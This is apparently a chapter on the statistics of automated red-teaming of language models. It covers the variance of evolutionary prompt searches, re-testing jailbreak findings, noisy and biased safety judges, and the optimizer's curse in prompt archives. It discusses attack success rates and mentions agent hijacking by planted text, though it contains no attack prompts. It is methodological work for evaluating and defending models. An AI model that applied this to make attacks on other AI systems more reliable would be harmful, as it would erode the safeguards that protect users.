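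Anthropic no longer lets users change the temperature of some models. It says that requests to Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8 return an error if they set a non-default temperature. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, version 1.0 of its Python library, from August 2026, no longer has a temperature parameter for ordinary messages. A tester targeting one of these models can't set the temperature to zero and has to treat each answer as a fresh random draw.

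A team that runs an open-weights model on its own hardware can therefore control every source of randomness in the table, if it accepts slower inference and keeps the same software. That isn't possible with a hosted target, even with carefully recorded seeds, which is a good reason to develop and debug a search on an open model. There is still reason to test hosted models, because many widely used systems are available only as hosted services, and a failure rate measured on Llama is weak evidence about theirs.

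### How far the uncontrolled sources can move a result

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an evolutionary search varies when its seed stays fixed. The experiment used program search on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of puzzles, rather than red-teaming. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash writes the starting programs for each puzzle. The search mutates and recombines them and occasionally prompts the model for a rewrite.

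A program's fitness is the share of the worked examples it reproduces, which a computer can check exactly. The language model therefore corresponds to the mutating model in a red-team search, and the experiment has no equivalent of a noisy target or judge.

The researchers ran one configuration eight times on the 120 puzzles of the public evaluation set, with eight model calls per puzzle, two of them for starting programs. All eight runs used the same stored starting programs and the same search seed, but the model generated new responses during each search. The runs solved 67.8, 66.3, 66.8, 63.8, 67.8, 68.3, 66.8 and 63.3 puzzles, with a mean of 66.4 and a standard deviation of 1.86. The scores are fractional because some puzzles have several test grids and earn partial credit.

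Twenty-three of the 120 puzzles, or 19%, got different scores in different runs. At this budget, the search made only about three calls per puzzle after the two for starting programs, so a few new answers were enough to change the outcome. The experiment doesn't separate ordinary sampling from the effects of batching, since both change what the model writes. With only eight runs, the standard deviation is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is about 1.2 to 3.8 if the scores are roughly normal.

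Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues then split this variation into two parts. A run can search every puzzle more than once, and they call each repeat a replica. Noise between replicas is about 0.9 puzzles. The rest is an offset of 1.63 puzzles that all replicas in the run share. Independent sources of variation add as squares, so a run with one replica has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{1.63^2 + 0.9^2} \approx 1.86.$$

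With three replicas in the same run, only the second part shrinks:

$$\sqrt{1.63^2 + \frac{0.9^2}{3}} \approx 1.71.$$

Tripling the search work therefore reduces the error by only 8%, and even a thousand replicas would leave it at 1.63. Three separate runs with one replica each would take the same amount of searching but reduce the error to $1.86/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.07.

Those eight runs shared their starting programs, so their spread doesn't include variation from sampling those programs. To measure that variation, the researchers used a budget of two calls per puzzle, enough to generate two starting programs but with no calls left for the search. Four repetitions from one stored set of starting programs had a standard deviation of 0.19 puzzles. Across three freshly sampled sets, it was 2.24, or 2.02 in a version that let the model write unrestricted Python. Using only the stored set would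 have made the reported error bar about twelve times too small.

The figure of 2.24 is only a rough guide because it comes from just three sets, but its difference from 0.19 is probably not due to chance. In one of the repetitions, the team also reran the original search with three replicas of all 120 puzzles and got the same result in every case. The search could be repeated exactly because it involved no new model answers.

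The method of measuring each source of variation separately applies to red-teaming, but these numbers don't carry over to attack success rates. A red-team search gets a new answer from the target for every prompt it tests, and perhaps a noisy verdict too, so two runs have more chances to diverge. But a success rate averaged over many prompts may change less than the prompts themselves do.

### Variance at several levels

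In both experiments the sources of randomness are nested. One set of starting prompts can lead to several runs, and each run can have several replicas or re-tests. Let $x_{ijk}$ be the result of re-test $k$ in run $j$ from starting set $i$. A simple model is

$$x_{ijk} = \mu + s_i + r_{ij} + e_{ijk},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average and the other terms are independent deviations due to the starting set, the run and the re-test. Their variances are $\sigma_S^2$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$. With $a$ starting sets, $b$ runs from each set and $n$ re-tests in each run, the variance of the overall average is

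$$\frac{\sigma_S^2}{a} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{ab} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{abn}.$$

This adds a term for the starting set to the earlier formula for runs and re-tests. More runs shrink the last two terms, and more starting sets shrink all three.

The ARC-AGI-2 figures, $\sigma_S = 2.24$, $\sigma_R = 1.63$ and $\sigma_E = 0.9$, can illustrate how much this matters. Suppose the researchers can run at most 12 searches of every puzzle. The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines a figure from the two-call experiment with figures from the eight-call experiment.

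| Starting sets | Runs per set | Replicas per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 2.78 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2.40 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.41 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 |

In the design with one starting set and four runs, the run averages have a standard deviation of 1.71, so a researcher would divide by $\sqrt{4}$ and report a standard error of about 0.86. That figure is correct if the claim covers only searches from that set. For searches from starting sets in general, the standard error is 2.40, and the researcher could not detect the difference from the data. The same limitation applies to a red-team study that starts every run from one fixed population, as the original ToxSearch experiments did.

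### Noise and drift

The formula assumes that all the runs use the same models. This assumption fails if there is *drift*, which happens when someone replaces the target or the judge but keeps its name. Averaging over more runs reduces noise but doesn't remove drift, and a larger experiment usually takes longer, which leaves more time for drift to occur.

Some model names are meant to refer to different models over time. On 24 November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced a new model under the name chat-latest and said the company would keep updating it. A search that used this name from 23 to 25 November would have tested two targets. Dated names are safer. Anthropic has told users that models with the same snapshot date are identical on every platform that offers them.

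Even a model with a dated name can become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and ordinary requests to it now return an error. Researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access. Without that access, a team can no longer reproduce a result on that model, however well the original paper documents the search.

Drift in the target model during a run can corrupt the archive. If an update makes the target more resistant, prompts tested before it keep their old, high scores, and new prompts, which face the harder target, can't displace them. The final archive then looks strong but contains many prompts that no longer work. Drift between runs can also distort comparisons. If a team runs method A in October and method B in November, an update could produce a difference unrelated to the methods. Alternating runs of A and B would reduce this risk.

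Testers can look for drift by sending the same control prompts at the start and end of an experiment, but this test isn't very sensitive. If about half the answers are harmful and the tester collects 200 each time, the difference between the two rates of harmful answers has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so a change of less than about 10 points could easily be noise. Detecting drift in the judge is easier. The tester can store some answers and have the judge score them again later. Because the answers are identical, any change in the scores must come from the judge. If the judge is a classifier that is normally deterministic, even one clearly changed score is a warning.

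### Replaying stored answers

To replay a run, the program reads stored answers wherever it would have called a model. These must include answers from the mutating model, the judge and the target. They must also be kept in order, because a run may send the same prompt twice and get different answers.

A successful replay shows that the published code, given the target's recorded answers, produces the published archive and attack success rate. Replaying can expose a wrong threshold, a missing prompt or an undocumented change to the code. A second judge can also score the same answers, to show how much the results depend on the judge. But a replay can't show what the search would have found with the second judge, because different scores would have led to different parents and then to prompts that the target never answered.

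Researchers can use stored answers to work out what would have happened under some other procedures. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had the model write 16 programs independently for each puzzle, saved them in order and calculated the results of different stopping rules. If they had stopped once two programs reproduced all the worked examples but disagreed about the new grid, they would have made 38% fewer calls and still solved 66.3 puzzles, the same as with all 16 programs. Stopping after the first program that reproduced the examples would have meant 73% fewer calls but about ten fewer puzzles solved.

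That calculation works because the stopping rule couldn't affect what the model wrote. But in an evolutionary search, each prompt depends on earlier selections. If someone changes the selection rule, the replay is valid only until the new rule picks a different parent. After that, the program has to call the models again because it needs children that the mutating model never wrote.

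## Whether a single finding holds up when re-tested

The smallest claim a tester can make from a red-team run is that one particular prompt makes the target fail. To check it, the tester sends the same prompt several more times and counts the failures. The target often fails on only some of the re-tests, so the tester needs to know how to interpret a mixed result.

If the target version, its settings and the judge stay fixed, the prompt's success probability $s(p)$ is a constant, $q$. In $n$ independent re-tests, the chance of at least one success is again $1-(1-q)^n$, and the chance that all $n$ succeed is $q^n$.

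### Ever succeeding and always succeeding

With ten re-tests, these two chances are very different for most values of $q$:

| Success probability $q$ | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | practically 0% |
| 0.1 | 65% | practically 0% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | practically 100% | 11% |
| 0.95 | practically 100% | 60% |
| 0.99 | practically 100% | 90% |

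If a tester counts a finding as confirmed when the prompt works at least once in ten new tries, a prompt with $q = 0.1$ passes about two times in three. If all ten tries must succeed, a prompt with $q = 0.8$ fails 89% of the time, although most developers would want to know about it. Two teams applying these rules to the same answers could disagree about nearly every prompt.

The sensible rule depends on the attacker. Someone at a chat window can easily ask again and can recognize a useful answer. That person cares whether the prompt ever succeeds, and a prompt with $q = 0.01$ has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. An attacker who plants text on a web page to hijack someone else's AI agent may get one attempt per victim, so $q$ itself is what matters. If the attack needs the agent to comply at ten steps, each with the same $q$, it works with probability $q^{10}$.

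OpenAI's public bug bounty for safety problems (2026) accepts a report that an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time, or $q \geq 0.5$. The program excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The announcement does not specify the number of trials, which matters when $q$ is near 0.5. In ten trials, a prompt with $q = 0.4$ succeeds five or more times 37% of the time, and one with $q = 0.6$ succeeds fewer than five times 17% of the time.

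The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking of attacks. Suppose every prompt from attack A has $q = 0.8$, while 40% of attack B's prompts always work and the rest never do. With one try per prompt, A scores 80% and B 40%. If a prompt counts only when it works on all ten of ten tries, A drops to 11% and B stays at 40%.

Real attacks also differ in how fast their success grows with more tries. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that one had a lower ASR than another with one try but a higher ASR with 15. They attribute this to differences in success probability between requests, which they model with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. Each try draws a new attack prompt as well as a new answer, so each probability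 describes a request under a given attack rather than one fixed prompt, but the arithmetic is the same.

One of their simulations uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 4, whose mean is about 0.09. If every request had that success probability, practically all of them would succeed at least once in 100 tries. With the beta distribution, only about 74% would, because many requests have success probabilities very close to zero. An average success rate therefore doesn't determine how many requests will ever succeed, so a tester needs to estimate $q$ for each one.

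### An interval for the success probability

If a prompt succeeds in ten out of ten trials, the tester can state with 95% confidence only that it works at least 74% of the time. This bound is the smallest success rate $q$ that would produce ten straight successes at least 5% of the time, found by solving $q^{10} = 0.05$. The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval fails here because it gives a margin of error of zero when the observed rate is 100%.

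The Wilson interval avoids this problem. If $\hat q$ is the observed success rate in $n$ trials and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat q + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| 0 of 10 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 40 of 50 | 0.67 to 0.89 |
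| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

(The lower limit for ten out of ten is 0.72 here, rather than 0.74, because this interval is two-sided and approximate.) Ten trials are enough to distinguish a prompt that nearly always works from one that nearly never does, but not a success rate of 0.5 from one of 0.9. A red-team report should give the number of successes, the number of trials and the interval for $q$. Readers can then work out the chance of success in one try, in a hundred tries or ten times in a row, which they can't do from a label such as "reproduced".

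The interval is valid only if the trials are independent and run under the same conditions. Each re-test should start a new conversation with a new random seed. The trial that led the search to keep the prompt doesn't count.

Keeping the conditions the same takes some care, even with an open model. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in several reasonable set-ups. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, depending on the template that wraps the user's message, the numerical precision of the model and the filter on permitted tokens. Without a system message, it fell to 47%. They reran the whole attack in each set-up, so these figures don't show how the $q$ of one fixed prompt would change, though $q$ probably depends on the same details. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and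 Tapwal (2026) want papers on attacks with adjustable settings to report the spread of ASRs across those settings, not only the best one.

Temperature is the setting most likely to mislead. Beyer and colleagues report that most research on attacks uses greedy decoding, which is the same as a temperature of zero. Repeating a prompt then gives the same result every time, apart from variations that batching causes. The observed rate is therefore 0 or 1, regardless of the prompt's $q$ at the temperature users get.

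A measured $q$ is also useful after the developer has tried to fix the problem. Kaur calculates how strongly a failed attack suggests that the fix worked, by comparing the chance of that failure if the fix worked with the chance if it did nothing. Suppose a prompt worked 90% of the time, and an effective fix would lower that to 10%. One refusal is nine times more likely if the fix worked than if it did nothing. If the prompt worked only 10% of the time before and an effective fix would lower that to 1%, it takes about 23 refusals in a row to provide the same evidence. A developer who wants to check future versions of a model with few attempts should therefore keep the prompts with a high $q$.

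### How often models change their answers

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how much models' answers vary when the same request is repeated. It sent 876 harmful requests from the public dataset BeaverTails to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A language model labeled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial answer or compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

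That range pools results from four temperatures, although the tester chooses the temperature. When only the seed changed, 13% to 24% of requests got more than one label at temperature 1.0, and 5% to 12% did at temperature zero. The range also includes changes to or from the partial category. On average across the models, 25% of requests changed label, but the figure is 18% if partial answers count as compliance and 11% if they count as refusals. Many of the changes were therefore between a refusal and a hedged answer, and fewer were between a refusal and full compliance.

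The share of requests that change label also depends on the number of answers per request. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, there is a 23% chance of mixed labels in five answers and a 64% chance in 20. Part of the gap between Larsen's pooled and fixed-temperature figures must come from this effect. A study with 100 answers per request would presumably find more changes in the same models.

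Larsen compares single answers with the majority label over all 20 answers. They agreed 92.4% of the time, or 94.2% to 97.7% when he fixed the temperature and used the majority of five answers. He recommends at least three answers per request. This is reasonable for sorting requests by a model's usual behaviour, but red-teamers are often interested in the less common answers. If a model refuses a request 17 times out of 20 and complies three times, the majority label is "refusal", yet an attacker would need only about seven tries on average to get a compliant answer. Among the 454 combinations of request and model with at least one compliant answer, Larsen estimates a median of two tries. That is probably too low for the full set of requests that could succeed, because 20 answers will often include no compliant one when the chance of compliance is only 1% or 2%.

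Larsen also checked how much of the variation came from the judge. He ran the judge at a temperature of zero, and when Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers to a request, the labels differed for only 0.2% of those requests. He then had a second judge from another company label the answers of two targets. When he kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He concludes that at least about two-thirds of the changes were real changes in the target's behaviour. This seems plausible, though it assumes that the judges didn't make the same mistakes.

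These were plain harmful requests, and the models refused most of them. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable group. For 89% of those 112 requests, Llama's most common label covered fewer than 16 of its 20 answers, compared with 22% of requests about hacking. Prompts from an evolutionary search could be more or less stable than these plain requests. If the search stops as soon as a prompt works once, the prompt may be near the boundary between refusal and compliance, where answers vary most. A longer search may find prompts well past that boundary.

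### Ten verdicts in a row

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chip company Qualcomm, studied prompts that automated attacks had actually produced. They used four attacks, five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and two judges, both versions of Llama Guard, a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. They ran each attack with five random seeds. Their metric, Consistency for Attack Success, counts a prompt as successful only if $k$ verdicts in a row are "harmful":

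$$\text{CAS}(k) = \prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is 1 if verdict $j$ is "harmful" and 0 otherwise. The corresponding ASR is the share of prompts that pass, and $k = 1$ gives the ordinary ASR.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that raising $k$ from 1 to 10 lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, target and judge that they compared. For PAIR, an attack in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks didn't change. The researchers conclude that relying on a single verdict overstates success, and they recommend requiring more than five.

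If the verdict comes from a fresh trial, the ordinary ASR is an unbiased estimate of the average $q$ over the prompts. The ten-verdict ASR estimates the average of $q^{10}$, which is lower whenever some prompts have a $q$ strictly between 0 and 1. As the number of verdicts $k$ grows, the average of $q^k$ approaches the share of prompts that never fail. This can be a useful quantity, but the difference between the two ASRs isn't evidence that the ordinary one overstates the success rate.

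The experiment also probably did not measure the consistency of the prompts. Monteuuis and colleagues start from the observation that a successful prompt often fails when re-sent. Part of their method section describes generating new answers, but other parts describe judging the same answer several times. Their results suggest that they re-sampled the judge and not the target. With the judge's temperature at zero, every curve was flat, so ten verdicts gave the same ASR as one. The target's standard temperature in these tests was 0.5. If the target had generated a new answer for each verdict, some answers would almost certainly have been refusals, and the ASR would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent judge. For Larsen's models, the label changed on roughly 10% to 20% of requests over just five answers at similar temperatures. Monteuuis and colleagues also attribute the whole decline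 to the judge's randomness. If so, the drop of 12 to 24 points measures how often Llama Guard changes its verdict on a fixed answer, and is at best a lower limit on the drop that re-sending the prompts would have shown.

Their largest effect also comes from the judge's temperature, but they describe it in two incompatible ways. In the introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points. In the results section, the same change lowers the ASR by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop, from 86% to 32%, for ten verdicts. The second version makes more sense, because a judge that flags an answer 91% of the time at temperature 1 flags it ten times in a row only 39% of the time. An error rate of about 9% per verdict would therefore be enough to produce most of the drop.

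Monteuuis and colleagues advise that authors needn't report the random seed when they only rank attacks, but their comparison of seeds is too small to provide much evidence for this. The ASR usually varied by at most 20 points between seeds, but by 50 points for one attack with the larger judge. They note that this test used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moves the ASR by 10 points. In their appendix, however, they calculate confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts and five seeds, or 5,000 results. At an ASR of 50%, that would give a margin of about 1.4 points. Ten prompts with five seeds give about 13 points, and even that is optimistic because five results for the same prompt aren't independent.

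Small test sets are common in this field. Beyer and colleagues point out that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate on similar requests runs from 42% to 58%, even if the target is deterministic. They list evaluations that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests. Re-testing each prompt more times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of requests. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) surveyed the literature and found that only about 5% of the papers it covered used statistical tests of the variation in ASR.

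Monteuuis and colleagues' practical advice about the judge holds up better. They advise authors to report its temperature, since a judge that samples its verdicts can change an attack success rate by tens of points. Setting the temperature to zero removes this variation but doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. If the judge flags a harmless answer 55% of the time at temperature 1, it will flag that answer every time at zero.

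### Judge noise and judge bias

Suppose a tester sends a prompt 50 times, has the judge score each answer once, and gets 25 harmful verdicts. Half the answers could have been plainly harmful and the other half refusals, or all 50 could have been borderline, with the judge equally likely to rule either way on each. To tell these cases apart, the tester can have the judge score every answer twice. The two verdicts will always agree in the first case, but only about half the time in the second. This needs no new answers from the target, so it usually takes little extra compute.

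Re-judging reveals noise, where the judge's verdict changes between runs, but not bias, where the judge makes the same mistake each time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe this distinction as one between reliability and validity, and they consider validity the more neglected problem.

The clearest example of a judge without noise is a keyword matcher. It counts any answer as a success unless the answer contains a phrase from a list of typical refusals, so it always scores the same answer the same way. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares such a matcher with two other judges, a classifier trained on human preferences and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. The paper tests eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack, which relies on translation, succeeded on 96% of the requests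 according to the matcher and 2.7% according to the language model. On one of the targets, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English. The matcher counted these as successes because they contained no refusal, and it would have done so on every repetition.

No judge was consistently stricter than the others. For an attack based on fictional scenarios, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37% according to the language model. The choice of judge therefore changed which attack looked best. Beyer and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared two popular judges on more than five million answers. The gap between the resulting ASRs depended on the attack and the target, and reached 25% for some attacks. A gap of that size shows that at least one judge is wrong or that the two use different definitions of harm, but it doesn't show which explanation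 is correct.

A judge's bias distorts results more when a prompt counts as successful if it works even once in many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 harmless answers is 63%. Nguyen and colleagues sent the 50 requests, without any attack, to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% according to the keyword matcher, 80% according to the classifier and 50% according to the language-model judge. It was about 42% in a quick manual reading without written criteria, which suggests that repeated sampling produces some real failures but that much of the 100% came from the keyword matcher's errors.

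If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can correct for them. Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the expected ASR also applies to re-tests of one prompt. If the judge flags a share $f$ of the answers, and TPR and FPR are again its rates for harmful and harmless answers, solving the formula for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{f-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 10 of 50 answers, so $f$ is about 0.2, and its TPR is 0.9. If its FPR is 0.1, the estimate of $q$ is 0.125. If its FPR is 0.2, the estimate is zero and all ten flags could be false alarms. A thousand more re-tests would measure $f$ more precisely but wouldn't help to choose between these two estimates of $q$.

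A judge's error rates have to be measured against independent labels, normally a person's, and on answers like those the attack produces, because accuracy on ordinary text may not carry over to them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to Beyer and colleagues' paper by several of the same researchers, collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under five attack methods. It then tested four widely used judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance, although earlier validation studies had reported high agreement with people.

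The title somewhat overstates the result. Schwinn and colleagues labeled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that judges handle easily. These judges are surely more accurate across all answers. But a red-team finding is by definition an answer that some judge has flagged, so flagged answers are the right group to study when checking findings. It is unclear how many of them were harmful, because the paper counts 1,437 as harmful and 5,205 as harmless but gives the percentages as 78% and 22%, the reverse of what the counts imply. The counts are more likely to be correct, because the paper also reports that the number of answers fell as the human harm rating rose. If they are, only about one in five flagged answers was harmful.

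Using several judges didn't solve the problem. For some kinds of request, the four judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong. When three judges were wrong about an answer, the fourth was usually wrong too. One judge, for example, was right 54% of the time overall but only 17% of the time on answers the other three got wrong. Independent mistakes would not cluster like this, so the judges probably share some weaknesses. A majority vote among them reduces noise but doesn't remove the bias they share.

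Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged answers for each request before declaring success. This works if the false alarms are independent. For example, if each flag has a 20% chance of being right, ten flagged answers have an 89% chance of including at least one that is harmful. It works much less well if the prompt causes the mistake, as in the translation example, where 50 flags could come from the same misunderstanding.

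The best check on a single finding is to have someone who hasn't seen the judge's verdicts label the answers from all 50 re-tests. An archive with hundreds of prompts needs sampling, and Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 outputs by hand for each new attack or defense. If 80 of 100 flagged answers turn out to be harmful, the 95% interval for the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right, is 71% to 87%. This is narrow enough to catch a badly biased judge but not to compare two attacks that differ by 5 points. The judge's error rates can differ between attacks and targets, so Chouldechova and colleagues want them reported separately for each.

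Human labels need a written definition of failure as well. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. Nguyen and colleagues' language-model judge gave low scores to vague or unconvincing answers. Both definitions are defensible, but they could lead to different verdicts on the same answer.

A finding can also be invalid because the request was acceptable to answer. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, taken from an earlier benchmark, with OpenAI's usage policy. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly acceptable for two. A prompt built on one of those two could succeed in 50 out of 50 re-tests, with a consistent judge, without showing a failure of the target.

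## Why selection favours lucky prompts

When a tester re-tests the prompts in a finished archive, many will probably score lower than they did originally, even if the target hasn't changed and the judge makes no mistakes. The search kept those prompts because they scored well, and some of them scored well by chance.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analysed this effect in business decisions. A decision maker estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning its errors average to zero, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate.

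The simplest example in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* has three options whose true values are all zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The overstatement grows with the number of options, from 0.56 standard deviations for two to 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. For 30 options it is about two, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig that the paper quotes. For 2,000 equally good prompts it would be about 3.4.

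Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ its estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $c$, for chosen, and the one with the highest true value $b$, for best. Then

$$V_c-\mu_c \;\ge\; V_c-\mu_b \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b.$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. The estimate of $b$ is unbiased, so the right-hand side averages zero, and the overstatement on the left must average at least zero.

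The size of the overstatement depends on how much the options' true values differ. If one option is far better than the rest, it usually wins on merit. With three options, the overstatement is 0.85 when their true values are equal and 0.54 when they lie one standard deviation apart. (The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed.) Equal true values are the worst case, and a population full of rewordings of one prompt is close to that case.

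Errors that all prompts share don't contribute to the winner's curse. If a judge scores every prompt 0.1 too high, the ranking stays the same, and selection doesn't increase the 0.1 error.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. If true values vary around a mean $\mu_0$ with standard deviation $\tau$, and the estimates have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected true value of an option with estimate $V$ is

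$$\mu_0 + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(V-\mu_0),$$

assuming that both distributions are normal. When $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are equal, this moves every estimate halfway back to the mean.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, the correction lowers the high scores but leaves the ranking unchanged, so it affects what the tester reports but not which prompts the search selects. The ranking can change when some prompts have had more trials than others. A prompt with one success in one trial has a higher raw success rate than a prompt with nine in ten, but if every success probability was equally likely beforehand, their expected success probabilities are 0.67 and 0.83. Ben-Haim objects that the correction requires knowing the prior distribution. A red-team tester can at least estimate it by re-testing a random sample of all the prompts the search tried.

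### How a lucky score survives

Smith and Winkler analyse a single choice, but an evolutionary search chooses again in every generation. Most such searches are also elitist, meaning they keep the best solutions found so far. Like ToxSearch, they usually score each prompt only once, which *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) calls *single-evaluation*. A lucky prompt therefore keeps its high score, even if it would do badly on a second trial.

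Suppose prompt A's scores from a graded judge average 0.4 and prompt B's average 0.6, both with a standard deviation of 0.15. A has only about a 1% chance of scoring 0.75 or more. But if the search tests 100 prompts like A, there is a 63% chance that at least one will score that high and take the archive cell. B then has a 16% chance of beating 0.75 on its single trial. If B doesn't, the program discards it, although it is the better prompt.

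*Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) points out that only an even luckier solution can displace a lucky one, so the scores in the archive may rise to levels that none of its solutions can reproduce. If the judge returns only 0 or 1, scores can't keep rising this way, because the first success already gets the maximum. But if a tie leaves the current prompt in place, a lucky prompt can hold its cell until the end of the run.

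Mutation makes the problem worse. Flageat and Cully compared MAP-Elites with a version that fills the same archive with random solutions instead of altering good ones. On three of four simulated robot tasks, MAP-Elites overstated the quality of its archive by more than the random version did. They attribute this to MAP-Elites repeatedly testing similar solutions until one scores well by luck. In red-teaming, if a prompt works 5% of the time and rewording it doesn't change that rate, testing 50 rewordings once each has a 92% chance of producing at least one success.

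In quality-diversity search, luck can also put a solution in the wrong cell. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks on four legs but is recorded as using three because of a faulty sensor reading. It is faster than any real three-legged walker, so it takes over that cell and the final archive contains no three-legged walkers. A red-team archive that sorts prompts by the kind of harm in the target's answer could fail the same way, because one unusual answer would be enough to misfile a prompt.

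### A worked example

Suppose a search tests 2,000 prompts once each and archives every prompt that succeeds. Twenty of the prompts are strong, with a success probability of 0.8, and the other 1,980 are weak, with a success probability of 0.05. On average the archive will contain $20 \times 0.8 = 16$ strong prompts and $1{,}980 \times 0.05 = 99$ weak ones that were lucky.

All 115 archived prompts have a recorded score of 1, but their average success probability is about 0.15. If the search picks parents at random from this archive, 86% of them will be weak.

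The tester can screen the archive by sending each prompt three more times. This takes $115 \times 3 = 345$ queries, or 17% of the original budget.

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Strong prompts kept | Weak prompts kept | Extra queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on its single trial | 16 | 99 | 0 |
| Also succeeds in all three extra trials | 8.2 | 0.01 | 345 |
| Also succeeds in at least two of the three | 14.3 | 0.7 | 345 |

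Requiring three successes removes almost all the weak prompts, but it also removes half of the strong ones, because $0.8^3$ is 0.51. Requiring two seems better for most purposes, because it keeps 90% of the strong prompts and lets through about one weak prompt. The program can skip the third trial when the first two have the same result, which saves about 100 of the 345 queries.

Sending all 2,000 prompts three more times would take 6,000 extra queries. The main benefit would be retesting the four strong prompts that failed their first trial.

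The screen works less well when strong prompts are rarer. With two strong prompts among the 2,000 instead of twenty, about 1.4 strong and 0.7 weak prompts would pass the two-in-three rule, so a third of the survivors would be weak. Real prompts also don't divide cleanly into strong and weak. A prompt that works 30% of the time passes the rule 22% of the time, and whether that counts as a mistake depends on what the tester is looking for.

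### Repeating trials during the search

Screening the final archive comes too late to help the search, which has already used much of its budget on the offspring of weak prompts. Researchers in noisy optimisation have therefore developed several ways to repeat trials during the search.

The simplest method is fixed re-sampling, which tests every new solution $N$ times and averages the scores. This divides the standard deviation of the error by $\sqrt{N}$, but it also divides the number of solutions the search can try by $N$. With ten trials each, the search in the example would reach only about two strong prompts, and most of its queries would go to weak ones that a single trial would have eliminated. The tester also has to choose $N$ in advance, usually without knowing how noisy the scores are.

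Adaptive re-sampling gives the extra trials to promising solutions. In the version that Flageat and Cully describe, a new solution can replace a cell's elite only if it still looks better after the same number of trials, and the program drops it early if it falls behind. Each challenge also gives the elite one more trial, so a lucky elite's inflated average gradually falls. The cell keeps a few other candidates in reserve in case the elite turns out to belong in another cell. This method can be slow because the number of trials for one solution depends on the results of others. The program therefore can't send all the trials at once, and a red-team search might spend most of its time waiting for answers. The method may also never retest a strong prompt that fails its first trial.

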